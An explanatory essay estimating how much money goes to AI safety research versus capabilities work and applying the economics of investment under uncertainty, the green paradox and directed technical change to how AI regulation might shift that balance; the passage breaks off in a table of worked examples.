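# How Regulation Shifts Money Between AI Safety and AI Capabilities

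## What counts as safety work, and who pays for it?

AI safety research is research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) and tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The field was tiny until recently. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that total spending on it was about $9 million in 2017. Today the companies that build AI pay for much of the work, from the same budgets they use to make AI more powerful.

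Governments have begun to regulate AI, or to talk about doing so, and investors often respond before any rule takes effect. A regulatory signal is any public act that changes what investors expect the rules to be. A draft bill or a court ruling can be one. Some signals point to modest duties, such as publishing test results, and others to liability for harm. The most extreme point to a pause, which is a temporary ban on training AI models more capable than today's best. Any of these signals could move money toward safety research, toward work that makes AI more capable, or out of AI. The outcome depends a good deal on who pays for safety research and where their money comes from.

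### Safety research, compliance and capabilities

Capabilities work is research, training and infrastructure meant to make AI systems able to do more. Compliance spending is money a company spends to show that it meets a legal requirement, such as money for audits, documentation and required tests. It may or may not add to safety knowledge. A developer that pays an auditor to certify its paperwork may learn nothing about its model. If the law requires a test the developer had never considered, spending the same amount on that test can teach it something new about the model.

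These definitions sort spending by its purpose, but a lot of spending has more than one. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer starts with a model that has learned only to continue text. People compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Raters tend to prefer harmless answers, so the model learns to refuse a request for a weapon recipe. They also prefer answers that are correct and to the point, which makes the model a product people will pay for. The method began as a safety topic and is now ordinary practice for commercial chatbots. Its cost can't be divided between safety and capabilities, because each comparison contributes to both.

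Tests for dangerous abilities are also hard to classify as safety, compliance or capabilities work. Developing the first test of whether a model can break into a computer network is safety research. If a law then requires the developer to rerun the test before every release, the reruns are compliance spending. Engineers can also use the results to find where the model is weak and make it more capable.

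Running costs are also hard to classify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI gave the 20% figure for its new monitoring in August. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train, study and run models. The monitoring is a large safety expense, but very little of it is research. It produces new knowledge only if somebody studies what it catches.

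Anyone who wants to regulate capabilities work still has to define it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to do so for a scheme that would limit the compute companies use to improve their models. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities, but they prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety. Their definition still deliberately errs toward counting too much, because they think including harmless work is a smaller mistake than missing real capabilities work. That seems right for a rule that companies will try to get around. But when measuring where money goes, counting every doubtful case as capabilities makes safety look smaller than it is.

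### Developers' own budgets

Developers are probably the largest source of safety money and certainly the least transparent. The best figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week at one company, and Anthropic decided for itself which work counted as safety. Anthropic also wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing frontier AI development.

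Converting the percentage into dollars requires estimating Anthropic's current compute spending and the share that goes to research and development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers, which puts research and development at about 60 percent of the total. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the total for both uses at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. If research and development still takes 60 percent, safety's 6 percent of that is about $360 million a quarter, or $1.4 billion a year. If growth in the customer business has reduced the research and development share to 30 percent, safety gets about $0.7 billion a year. Neither estimate includes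 salaries.

No comparable public figure seems to exist for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so outsiders have looked for substitutes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) counted publications, using a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, roughly the opposite of what the two companies' reputations would suggest. Commenters soon pointed out that the count had missed a separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. A more serious problem is that developers publish very little of the research that improves their best models, so most of the total is missing from the count. The count is informative about what companies choose to publish, but it would be hard to draw broader conclusions from it.

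Headcounts give a similar but even less precise picture. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing and found that investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Still, the absolute sums have grown greatly. Around 2023, the safety teams of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture together cost only about $32 million a year, excluding most of their compute, according to an estimate based on approximate team sizes, salaries and overheads.

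### Philanthropy

For most of the field's history, a few donors funded most of its work. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. It is on course to give more than twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, but it does not publish every grant, so outsiders can only estimate the total.

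Other donors are growing faster. By its own count, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy givers, had directed a total of $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, some to other causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, plans to give $20 million to $40 million. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, could outgrow them all. It plans to give away $1 billion in 2026, but across causes that range from life sciences to AI resilience, and model safety is only one part of AI resilience.

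Adding these up risks counting the same dollar several times. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (FAR.AI, 2026), a safety research nonprofit's account of its 2025 fundraising, lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among the nonprofit's backers. It also lists a Georgetown University think tank that began with a $55 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and a fund that AI developers support through their industry body. Much of this money also pays for policy work, training and events. With those caveats, a total of $0.3 billion to $1 billion for 2026 seems reasonable. The low end includes only Longview's first half-year, Macroscopic and the bottom of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's range. The high end extends Longview's pace to the full year and leaves about $0.5 billion for Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation together.

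### Governments

Governments began funding safety work on a large scale in 2023, when Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. With later additions, the institute's commitments total about $159 million. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, has put about $74 million into a programme on AI with safety guarantees. Canada has committed about $36.5 million to its own institute and Australia about $19.7 million. The US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme, which included $5 million in philanthropic money from Open Philanthropy.

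These commitments add up to roughly $310 million, but they cover several years and pay for different things, such as research grants and civil servants who test models. No worldwide annual total seems to exist. Spread over about three years, the commitments would come to $0.1 billion a year, and a figure of $0.2 billion a year allows for programmes missing from the list.

### Venture capital

Some investors now expect to profit from safety. The available yearly count comes from New Market Pitch, a market-research vendor that benefits if the market looks active. Its *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* puts equity investment in AI safety start-ups at about $369 million in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. Three rounds account for more than four fifths of the 2026 money, so one investor's decision could reverse the trend.

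The label "AI safety" is also applied loosely. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* covers red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), guardrails, governance tools and security platforms. Goodfire, which raised $50 million, does research on interpretability. Protect AI, which raised $108.5 million, sells security products for companies that use AI. If customers buy such products to satisfy a regulator, investors are betting on compliance spending. A new rule could raise spending across the whole category without funding any new research on how to make AI safe.

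### The money for capabilities

Venture investment in AI reached $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61 percent of all venture capital worldwide, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The vendor's figure for safety start-ups that year, $626 million, is about a quarter of one percent of the AI total. Fortune (2026) reported that AI-related start-ups raised another $171 billion in February 2026 alone, a record due to OpenAI, Anthropic and the robotaxi company Waymo.

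Some of this money doesn't fund capabilities work. The OECD identifies AI firms partly by keywords in their descriptions, so the total can include a company that applies existing models to medical records as well as one that trains new models. Firms in computing infrastructure and hosting received $109.3 billion of the 2025 total. Under a separate classification, generative AI firms received $35.3 billion.

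Venture figures also leave out what governments invest and what established companies such as Amazon and Alphabet spend from their own revenue. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related capital investment in the European Union alone reached as much as €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times that year's worldwide venture investment in AI. But capital spending also goes toward serving customers, since the same data center can train a new model one month and answer users' questions the next. Adding venture capital to capital spending would also count some money twice. When a start-up uses investors' money to rent servers from Amazon, that money helps pay for servers already counted in Amazon's capital spending.

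### A rough safety share

The safety share is spending on safety research divided by total spending on safety research and capabilities. Because the figures are rough, we calculate it twice, first with assumptions that lower the share and then with assumptions that raise it. The high case assumes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spend as much on safety compute as the upper estimate for Anthropic, which nobody outside the companies can check.

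| Annual rate, 2026 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety compute | $0.7bn (Anthropic only) | $4.3bn (three developers) |
| Philanthropy | $0.3bn | $1.0bn |
| Governments | $0.1bn | $0.2bn |
| Venture capital for safety start-ups | none counted | $1.0bn |
| **Safety total** | **$1.1bn** | **$6.5bn** |
| Capabilities money | $259bn (all AI venture investment, 2025 figure) | $68bn (the three developers' other research compute) |
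| **Safety share** | **about 0.4%** | **about 9%** |

The two answers differ by a factor of about twenty. The safety total accounts for a factor of six, and the choice of what counts as capabilities spending accounts for a factor of nearly four. Most of the gap between the two safety totals comes from the developers' own compute. Neither answer is a good best guess. The low case counts every AI start-up as capabilities work, even one that only applies existing models, but it leaves out established companies' spending from their own revenue, so the true share could be even lower. The high case leaves out the cost of building data centers and counts security products as research.

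Disclosure by developers would narrow the range more than anything else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the purpose of each computing job and publish the totals. Its sample disclosures show capabilities research taking 66 percent of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20 percent with one, but these figures are illustrative, and no company has reported them.

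### Dollars, shares and results

A policy can change the amount spent on safety research, safety's share of total spending, or what each safety dollar achieves, and one can rise while another falls. Suppose a country spends $5 billion on safety and $95 billion on capabilities. A strict new rule frightens investors, and spending falls to $4 billion on safety and $36 billion on capabilities. Safety research has lost a fifth of its money, but its share has doubled from 5 to 10 percent. Someone who thinks safety requires a fixed amount of work will call that a loss, while someone who sees a race between safety knowledge and capability will probably call it a gain.

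What a dollar achieves is harder to observe than the amount spent, and may matter more. A rule that gives outside researchers access to the best models could help existing grants achieve more without new funding. A rule that ties up scarce safety researchers in paperwork could make safety work less productive even as recorded spending on it rises. Time also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new ability arrives.

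Economists often use difference-in-differences to test whether a rule caused such a change. The method compares the change in a group affected by the rule with the change in a similar group that is not. Suppose investors put $100 million a month into start-ups in each of two countries, and one country then passes an AI law. A year later, its start-ups receive $110 million a month, while the other country's receive $130 million. Investment rose by $10 million with the law and by $30 million without it, so the method estimates that the law reduced investment by $20 million a month, even though investment in that country grew.

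That answer holds only if investment would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries, and if the law did not affect investment in the second. Suppose that monthly investment would have reached $120 million in each country without the law, but the law moved $10 million of it from the first country to the second. The method still gives an estimated loss of $20 million, twice the true loss in the first country, even though total investment has not changed. This is a serious weakness for studying where money goes, especially since AI investors can easily move money across borders.

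## Why do investors react before a rule takes effect?

A data center takes years to pay for itself, so its value depends heavily on the rules its owner will face later. A draft bill can change that value immediately, even if it never becomes law. Investors can wait until they know what the rule will be, or hurry to finish projects before it takes effect. Economists have studied both responses, mostly outside AI.

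### The value of waiting

Business schools teach that a company should invest in a project when the project's expected earnings, discounted to today's money, are at least equal to its cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains why this rule fails when the company can't get its money back but can delay the decision. By investing now, the company gives up the chance to learn more and then decide against the project. The option value of waiting is the value of keeping that chance until the uncertainty clears.

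Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now brings an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen raises the expected profit to $386 in today's money. Waiting is better even for a company that doesn't mind risk, because the company avoids building a factory that would lose money. Building now would be the better choice only if the factory cost less than $642. The effect was sometimes larger in simulations for *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), where it could be best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost.

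A company facing a proposed rule can invest now or wait for the outcome. In this invented example, with all figures in today's money, a data center costs $10 billion, and legislators will vote in a year on a rule that would make it unprofitable. If the company builds now and the rule fails, the data center is worth $15 billion, a profit of $5 billion. If the rule passes, the company can recover only $4 billion by selling the equipment or finding another use for it, so it loses $6 billion. A company that waits for the vote builds only if the rule fails, and its profit is then $4 billion because it has lost a year of business.

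If the rule has a 30 percent chance of passing, the expected profit is $1.7 billion from building now (70 percent of $5 billion, minus 30 percent of $6 billion) and $2.8 billion from waiting (70 percent of $4 billion). Under the business-school rule, the company would build today, but it does better by waiting. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities, and for a data center from which the company could recover $9 billion.

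| Chance that the rule passes | Build now, $4bn recoverable | Build now, $9bn recoverable | Wait for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.9bn | $4.4bn | $3.6bn |
| 20% | $2.8bn | $3.8bn | $3.2bn |
| 30% | $1.7bn | $3.2bn | $2.8bn |
| 50% | −$0.5bn | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |
| 70% | −$2.7bn | $0.8bn | $1.2bn |

If $4 billion is recoverable, waiting is the better choice once the chance of the rule exceeds about 14 percent. Building now has a positive expected profit until that chance reaches 45 percent, so between 14 and 45 percent the company should delay a project even though it looks profitable. If $9 billion is recoverable, waiting is better only when the chance exceeds 50 percent.

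More generally, let p be the probability that the rule passes, D the profit that delay costs if the rule fails, and L the loss on a finished data center if it passes. Building now is better than waiting when

(1 − p) × D > p × L.

This is a version of the rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (working paper 1980, journal article 1983). An investor should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. The $5 billion profit isn't in the formula, so it matters only if a more profitable project also costs more to delay. Bernanke showed that a project with an arbitrarily large expected profit can still be worth deferring, because the value of waiting comes from the chance of bad news. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* applies the approach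 to hiring and new products as well as equipment.

AI probably differs most from these textbook cases in the cost of delay. Pindyck notes that a company may have to invest quickly to get ahead of its competitors, and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) are in that position. If a year's delay cost our imaginary company $4 billion of its $5 billion profit, waiting would be the better choice only if the rule had more than a 40 percent chance of passing. A threat of regulation that would stop investment in a less competitive industry might therefore have little effect on investment in AI.

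It also matters when the uncertainty will end. Waiting is useful only if the company will learn something, and Bernanke points out that uncertainty with no prospect of ending soon doesn't cause delay. A bill with a scheduled vote should therefore delay more investment than vague talk of future regulation, unless the talk also makes investors expect lower profits.

### Building before the deadline

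Suppose the rule in the example exempts any data center already running when it passes. Building now then earns $5 billion whether or not the rule passes, while waiting still earns an expected $2.8 billion if the rule has a 30 percent chance of passing. The reason to build early gets stronger as the rule becomes more likely.

The best-known theory of such a rush comes from research on oil. The owner of an oil field can sell the oil now or later. If climate policy will shrink demand, oil left in the ground loses value, so the owner pumps faster today and emissions rise before the policy starts. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn named this the green paradox in 2008, although *The End of Oil* (Kellogg, 2024) traces the mechanism to work by Sinclair in 1992.

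*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) found some evidence for the green paradox. It studied the Waxman-Markey bill, a US climate bill from 2009 and 2010, using a prediction market in which people bet on whether the bill would pass. When the odds of passage rose, the price of oil futures (contracts for later delivery) fell, especially for distant delivery dates. This is what should happen if producers respond by selling more oil sooner. The paper estimates that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4 percent.

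The oil price may also fall for another reason: people who expect limits on oil may stop buying equipment that burns it, which lowers both the price and consumption. Kellogg credits this objection to earlier work by Lemoine. Kellogg also cites two studies that reached opposite conclusions about how the 2015 Paris climate agreement affected oil producers' investment.

Kellogg simulated a world in which oil demand falls to zero over 75 years. Oil wells are expensive to drill and can produce for decades, so producers who expect demand to fall have less reason to drill new ones. In the main simulation, this effect outweighed the rush to extract oil before demand fell. Producers who anticipated the decline extracted 4.8 percent less oil in total than producers who did not. When Kellogg instead assumed that investments paid off immediately, foresight raised extraction, but by only 2.3 percent.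 Adding the assumption that every producer discounts future profits at just 3 percent a year raised the figure to 11 percent.

Companies are most likely to rush when they can collect most of the profit before the deadline, or when the rule exempts what already exists. A rush is also more likely if they can speed up without building much. They are more likely to delay when new spending would pay off mainly after the deadline and they will soon know whether the rule is coming. The same news about a rule can cause both, if oil or gas producers run existing wells harder while they cancel new ones.

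### How much does policy uncertainty reduce investment?

Economists needed a measure of policy uncertainty to test whether it reduces investment. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) counted articles in ten US newspapers that contained a word about the economy, a word about uncertainty and a word about policy, such as "regulation" or "Congress". It adjusted the counts for the total number of articles each newspaper published. To check the method, trained students read 12,000 articles and judged which ones discussed uncertainty about economic policy. An index based on their judgments closely followed the automated one.

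The researchers then used data on about 21,600 listed US companies from 1985 to 2012. They compared companies that sell a lot to the government with companies that sell little, to see whose investment fell more when uncertainty rose, an approach that resembles difference-in-differences. The index rose by 135 percent between 2006 and 2012. For a company that makes a quarter of its sales to the government, the results imply that the quarterly investment rate fell by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2 percent. They also imply that annual employment growth fell by 4.6 percentage points, compared with average growth of 3.4 percent.

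Across the US economy, a rise in uncertainty of about that size preceded a fall of roughly 6 percent in investment. Baker and colleagues warn that neither result proves causation. Governments often change policy because the economy is in trouble, so a slump could produce both the uncertainty and the fall in investment. The company-level comparison partly addresses this problem because it removes the effects of anything that affects all companies equally. But companies that depend on government contracts may differ from the rest in other ways.

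Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, tested the theory of waiting more directly. Uncertainty had a stronger link with lower investment at companies whose investments are harder to reverse. The theory predicts this, although a recession might also hit those companies harder. According to Purdue University's summary of the work, *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017), quarterly investment rates fall by about 8.7 percent on average when policy uncertainty doubles. The fall deepens for four or five quarters and can last for eight, and companies then make up for some of the investment they put off. Elections don't seem to explain the pattern. Karolyi, in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, notes that the policy uncertainty index also moves a good deal in non-election years, for instance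 during disputes over the US debt ceiling.

Uncertainty also seems to affect the sale of whole companies. *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?* (Bonaime, Gulen and Ion, 2016) found fewer mergers when political and regulatory uncertainty was high. The link was strongest for deals that are hard to undo. Venture investors often get their money back when a larger company buys a start-up. If they expect fewer buyers, they have less reason to fund start-ups, including ones that work on safety.

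These studies measure uncertainty across all kinds of policy. Research on medical devices comes closer to what an AI developer might face under a new approval regime. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) used three decades of US Food and Drug Administration decisions and found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of device spent 34 percent longer in the process, or 7.2 months, than the next company to do so. The final version (2017) estimates that such a delay costs at least 7 percent of what a company spends to launch a new high-risk device.

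The delay arose largely because nobody had settled what an application should contain or how the regulator would judge it. The device's technical novelty had little to do with it. After the agency published formal guidance, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent. The share of companies short of money was also 25 to 52 percent lower among first entrants than among later ones. If AI regulation works similarly, a requirement to pass safety tests would cost developers less when the regulator publishes the tests at the same time. Unclear tests would be hardest on small companies, which are less able to pay for months of delay.

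### Signals that investors don't believe

A rule has much less effect on long-lived investments if investors expect the next government to repeal it. In the data center example, suppose everyone expects the rule, if it passes, to be repealed within two years. The data center might then be worth $12 billion even with the rule in force. Building now would make money whichever way the vote went, so the company would have little reason to wait. It might start construction but put off ordering the chips, because the building will easily outlast a two-year ban but the chips may be outdated by the end of it.

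Bernanke's paper models how investors gradually come to believe a signal. Energy exporters form a cartel, and companies in an importing country don't know whether it will last. They can buy energy-intensive equipment, which pays best if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving equipment, which brings a moderate return either way. They can't convert one into the other. At first they expect the cartel to collapse and keep buying energy-intensive equipment. As it survives, they become less sure and stop investing, even though both kinds of equipment would earn something and idle money earns nothing. Once they are convinced the cartel will last, they spend everything they have saved on energy-saving equipment.

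If investors doubt an AI law at first, investment might hardly change in the first year, fall sharply in the second and then recover as money moves into products that fit the law. A study that covered only one of these periods could conclude that the law did nothing, did serious harm or started a boom, depending on the period.

Doubts about whether a policy will last can also weaken policies meant to encourage investment. Pindyck argues that when uncertainty is high, tax incentives may have to be very large to have much effect, and that a stable and credible policy may do more. He gives the example of trade reform, which can reduce investment if companies are unsure about future tariffs and prefer to keep their money in assets they can sell. The same would apply to a law meant to create a market for independent safety testing. Investors who expected its repeal would be unlikely to fund a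 company that needed five years to develop good tests.

It is harder to say how much a policy's credibility matters in practice. In 1990 Pindyck called the gap between theory and evidence "disturbing", and the newspaper indexes have filled only part of it. They combine doubts about whether a government will adopt a policy with doubts about what the policy will do, and they don't separately measure whether investors expect it to last.

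### Would waiting hit capabilities harder than safety?

None of these studies covers AI developers, so applying them to AI is inference. Regulatory uncertainty would probably delay capabilities spending more than safety research, because much of the capabilities money goes into data centers and chips. Pindyck notes that even new computers resell for well below what they cost. Safety research money goes mostly to salaries and rented compute, and a company can stop renting compute with little loss.

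Resale may also help less than it seems to. One developer can sell its chips to another, but Bernanke points out that the economy as a whole still has to hold all the equipment, and that second-hand prices reflect this. If a pause stopped every developer from training larger models, they could all be trying to sell their chips at once. But if a rule restricted only training, a data center would keep much of its value as long as there was enough demand for existing models, because its owner could run those models there instead. How much investment the threat of a pause delays therefore depends partly on demand for the AI that the pause would still allow.

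Even if investors delay only capabilities spending, ordinary policy uncertainty wouldn't change the safety share much. Suppose safety research receives 5 percent of combined spending, and capabilities spending falls by 8.7 percent, the average effect that Gulen and Ion found when policy uncertainty doubled. If safety spending stays the same, its share rises only to about 5.5 percent. A serious threat of a pause could have a much larger effect, but it would be far more extreme than the events these studies cover.

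The flexibility of safety spending also makes it easy to cut. If a regulatory signal lowers a developer's value or makes its next funding round harder, managers will look for quick savings. They can't recover what they have already spent on a data center, but they can stop hiring. Baker and colleagues found mixed evidence on how likely this is. Hiring slowed at companies that depended on government purchases, but uncertainty about health care or financial regulation in particular had no significant link with hiring in those industries, although investment fell. A company also can't recover what it spends on hiring and training, as Pindyck notes, so it has a reason to delay new hires but also to keep the researchers it already has.

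A pause announced well in advance could also cause a rush. A developer that already owns enough chips could train a larger model before the deadline and, if the rule allowed it, sell access afterward. Training a model takes much less time than building a data center, so it is closer to the quick investments that made a rush more likely in Kellogg's simulations. The developer might put off new construction and move as much of its existing compute as possible into training, possibly taking some from safety research.

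## Can regulation redirect research money as well as reduce it?

Regulation can change what researchers work on as well as how much investors spend. New inventions made air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable, and more energy-efficient after oil prices jumped. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) cites this history and shows how a government could deliberately cause such a switch. Directed technical change is the theory that prices, market size and policy determine which technologies research money improves.

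If the theory applies to AI, a rule that makes dangerous AI less profitable could increase safety research even while total spending falls. The effect depends largely on whether safety research competes with capabilities work or relies on it.

### How a tax can tip research from one technology to another

The model has a clean technology and a dirty one, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, and scientists work on whichever they expect to be more profitable to improve. An improvement earns more if the product it helps to make is expensive, which favors the less advanced technology because its output is scarcer. It also earns more in a large industry, where more people can use it. Past research also makes further research more profitable, because each invention improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, which is worth more when the machine is already good.

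If buyers can easily replace one product with the other, market size and past research outweigh price. The leading technology attracts all the research and gets further ahead. A government can reverse this by taxing the dirty product. If research is equally likely to succeed in both fields, and leaving out a small correction for the size of each invention, all research moves to the clean technology when

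(1 + t)^e × (C/D)^k > 1.

C and D are the productivities of the clean and dirty technologies, and t is the tax as a fraction of the dirty product's price. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how readily buyers switch. If e is 4, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of the dirty product raises clean sales relative to dirty sales by about 4 percent. The exponent k equals (1 − a) × (e − 1), where a is the share of machines in production.

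Suppose the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one, e is 4 and a is one third, so k is 2. Without a tax, clean research earns only a quarter as much as dirty research (one half squared), and nobody does it. A 42 percent tax is just enough to make clean research more profitable, because 1.42 to the fourth power is slightly more than 4. A subsidy that more than quadrupled the profit from clean research would also work. If the clean technology then improves by 5 percent a year, it catches up in about 14 years. After that the government can drop the tax, because clean research is more profitable without it.

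If the government waits ten years while the dirty technology improves by 5 percent a year, the tax needed to make the switch rises to about 81 percent, and the clean technology takes about 24 years to catch up. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a tax with a research subsidy, because a tax high enough to redirect research on its own would distort the economy more than necessary.

### What fuel prices and carbon markets did to research

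Scientists in this example all switch at once, but real companies respond more gradually. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied 3,412 holders of car patents from 1986 to 2005. It classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. To screen out minor inventions, it counted only inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan.

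Fuel prices move differently across countries, largely because of taxes, and carmakers depend on different countries for their sales. The researchers therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company, based on where it had sought patents before 1986. They could then compare companies whose main markets had different price changes in the same year. A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones.

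Companies also tended to keep researching the kind of technology they already knew. A company with a 10 percent larger stock of dirty patents later filed about 5.6 percent more dirty patents, but only 1.4 percent more clean ones. This fits the theory's prediction that past research attracts more research.

The European Union's carbon market had a similar effect. It requires plants that meet certain criteria to have permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, used those criteria to separate the market's effect on patenting from other influences. They found that the market raised low-carbon patenting at regulated companies by as much as 10 percent and had no effect on other companies.

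Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, review the wider literature and find ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices, although they helped write some of the main studies. Patents are an imperfect measure of research spending, especially in a field as secretive as AI. The danger from an AI model also has no price that companies can plan around, as fuel and carbon do.

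The evidence is thinner for standards that companies can meet only with new technology. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required cuts of about 90 percent in major car pollutants. Carmakers couldn't achieve this with the engines they had. They won some delays, but put catalytic converters on most new American cars from the 1975 model year. This is only one case, and an impossible standard would have a different result.

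Aghion and colleagues also tested an index of how strictly countries limited tailpipe pollutants, and found no significant effect on clean or dirty patents. But the estimate was very imprecise. Each step up the 0-to-5 index could have had any effect on clean patents from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third. Carmakers could also meet many of these limits by cleaning the exhaust of a combustion engine, so the index is a poor test of whether a standard can move an industry to a new technology.

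### Was the new research extra?

A company can pay for clean research by cancelling other research. Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, looked for this in American data. Industries that did little energy research didn't cut their research budgets when energy research grew elsewhere, so the money seems to have come from within the energy-related industries.

They then compared the patents of 31 companies working on alternative energy. Each additional energy patent came with about one fewer patent of another kind, which suggests complete displacement, but the result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. They found no displacement among 13 companies working on car technology, though the sample was small. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also found none under the European carbon market. According to a summary by the consultancy Swiss Economics,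 other patenting at the regulated companies, if anything, rose by 0.8 percent.

What the new research displaces also matters. At 12 oil refiners, the share of patents in refining and drilling tended to fall when the share in alternative energy rose. In a summary also titled *Where does energy R&D come from?*, Popp argues that this helps climate policy because the companies were giving up research that would have increased the supply of fossil fuels.

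The equivalent for AI would be a developer moving researchers from capabilities to safety. But a new rule could also move safety researchers from alignment research to required tests. Popp also warns that the supply of researchers grows slowly, so part of a sudden increase in funding goes to higher salaries. A law that doubled the demand for AI safety researchers within a year would probably have the same problem.

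### Can regulation pay for itself?

In the 1990s the Harvard economist Michael Porter argued that strict but well-designed environmental rules can help the companies that have to follow them. The weak form of the Porter hypothesis is that such rules lead companies to innovate. The strong form is that the innovations save or earn more than the rules cost.

The research on fuel prices and the carbon market supports the weak form, at least for policies that put a price on harm, but it doesn't extend to regulation in general. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied France, where many labor rules apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold. Companies just below it also innovate less in response to new demand, presumably because growth would bring them under the rules.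 An AI law that applied only to companies above a certain size could discourage research in the same way, including safety research at start-ups.

Patent counts can't confirm the strong form, because they don't show whether companies made more money. Popp and Newell cite an Austrian survey in which most companies had cancelled or postponed other research to meet new limits on volatile organic compounds, a group of chemicals common in solvents. For the strong form to hold, the gains from regulation would have to outweigh the losses from cancelling or delaying that research. Acemoglu and colleagues' model also predicts slower growth while the clean technology catches up.

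Regulation could increase safety research even if only the weak form is true. In that case, developers would pay for safety out of profits they would otherwise have kept or spent on capabilities, so they would have a reason to resist the rules or move elsewhere.

### Does safety replace capabilities or depend on them?

A wind farm can replace a coal plant, but an interpretability tool can't replace a chatbot. The tool is useful only if somebody builds a chatbot that people want to use. Economists call such products complements, and in the model they have an elasticity of substitution below 1.

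If e in the worked example is 0.5 instead of 4 and everything else stays the same, research on the technology that is behind earns about 26 percent more than research on the leader, without any tax. If safety is the technology that is behind, companies can be expected to fund safety research on their own whenever a lack of safety holds back sales. This probably applies to some work, such as making a chatbot reliable enough for a bank. It is much less likely to apply to research on preventing harm to outsiders, because customers have little reason to pay for it.

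The example also assumes a fixed number of scientists who must work on one technology or the other, so money can't leave the field. In Aghion and colleagues' car model, consumers can spend their money on something else. Let b be the percentage by which total car sales fall when the overall price rises by 1 percent. The researchers assume that e is greater than b, so expensive fuel increases sales of clean cars. If e is less than b, the same equations imply that clean car sales fall too.

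The table applies those equations to AI with invented numbers. Customers spend 90 percent of their AI budget on capabilities and 10 percent on safety, b is 1.5, and the government taxes capabilities at 10 percent. Only e changes between the rows.

| Elasticity of substitution (e) | Safety sales | Capabilities sales | Safety's share of sales before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (close substitutes) | +24% | −16% | rises from 10% to 14% |
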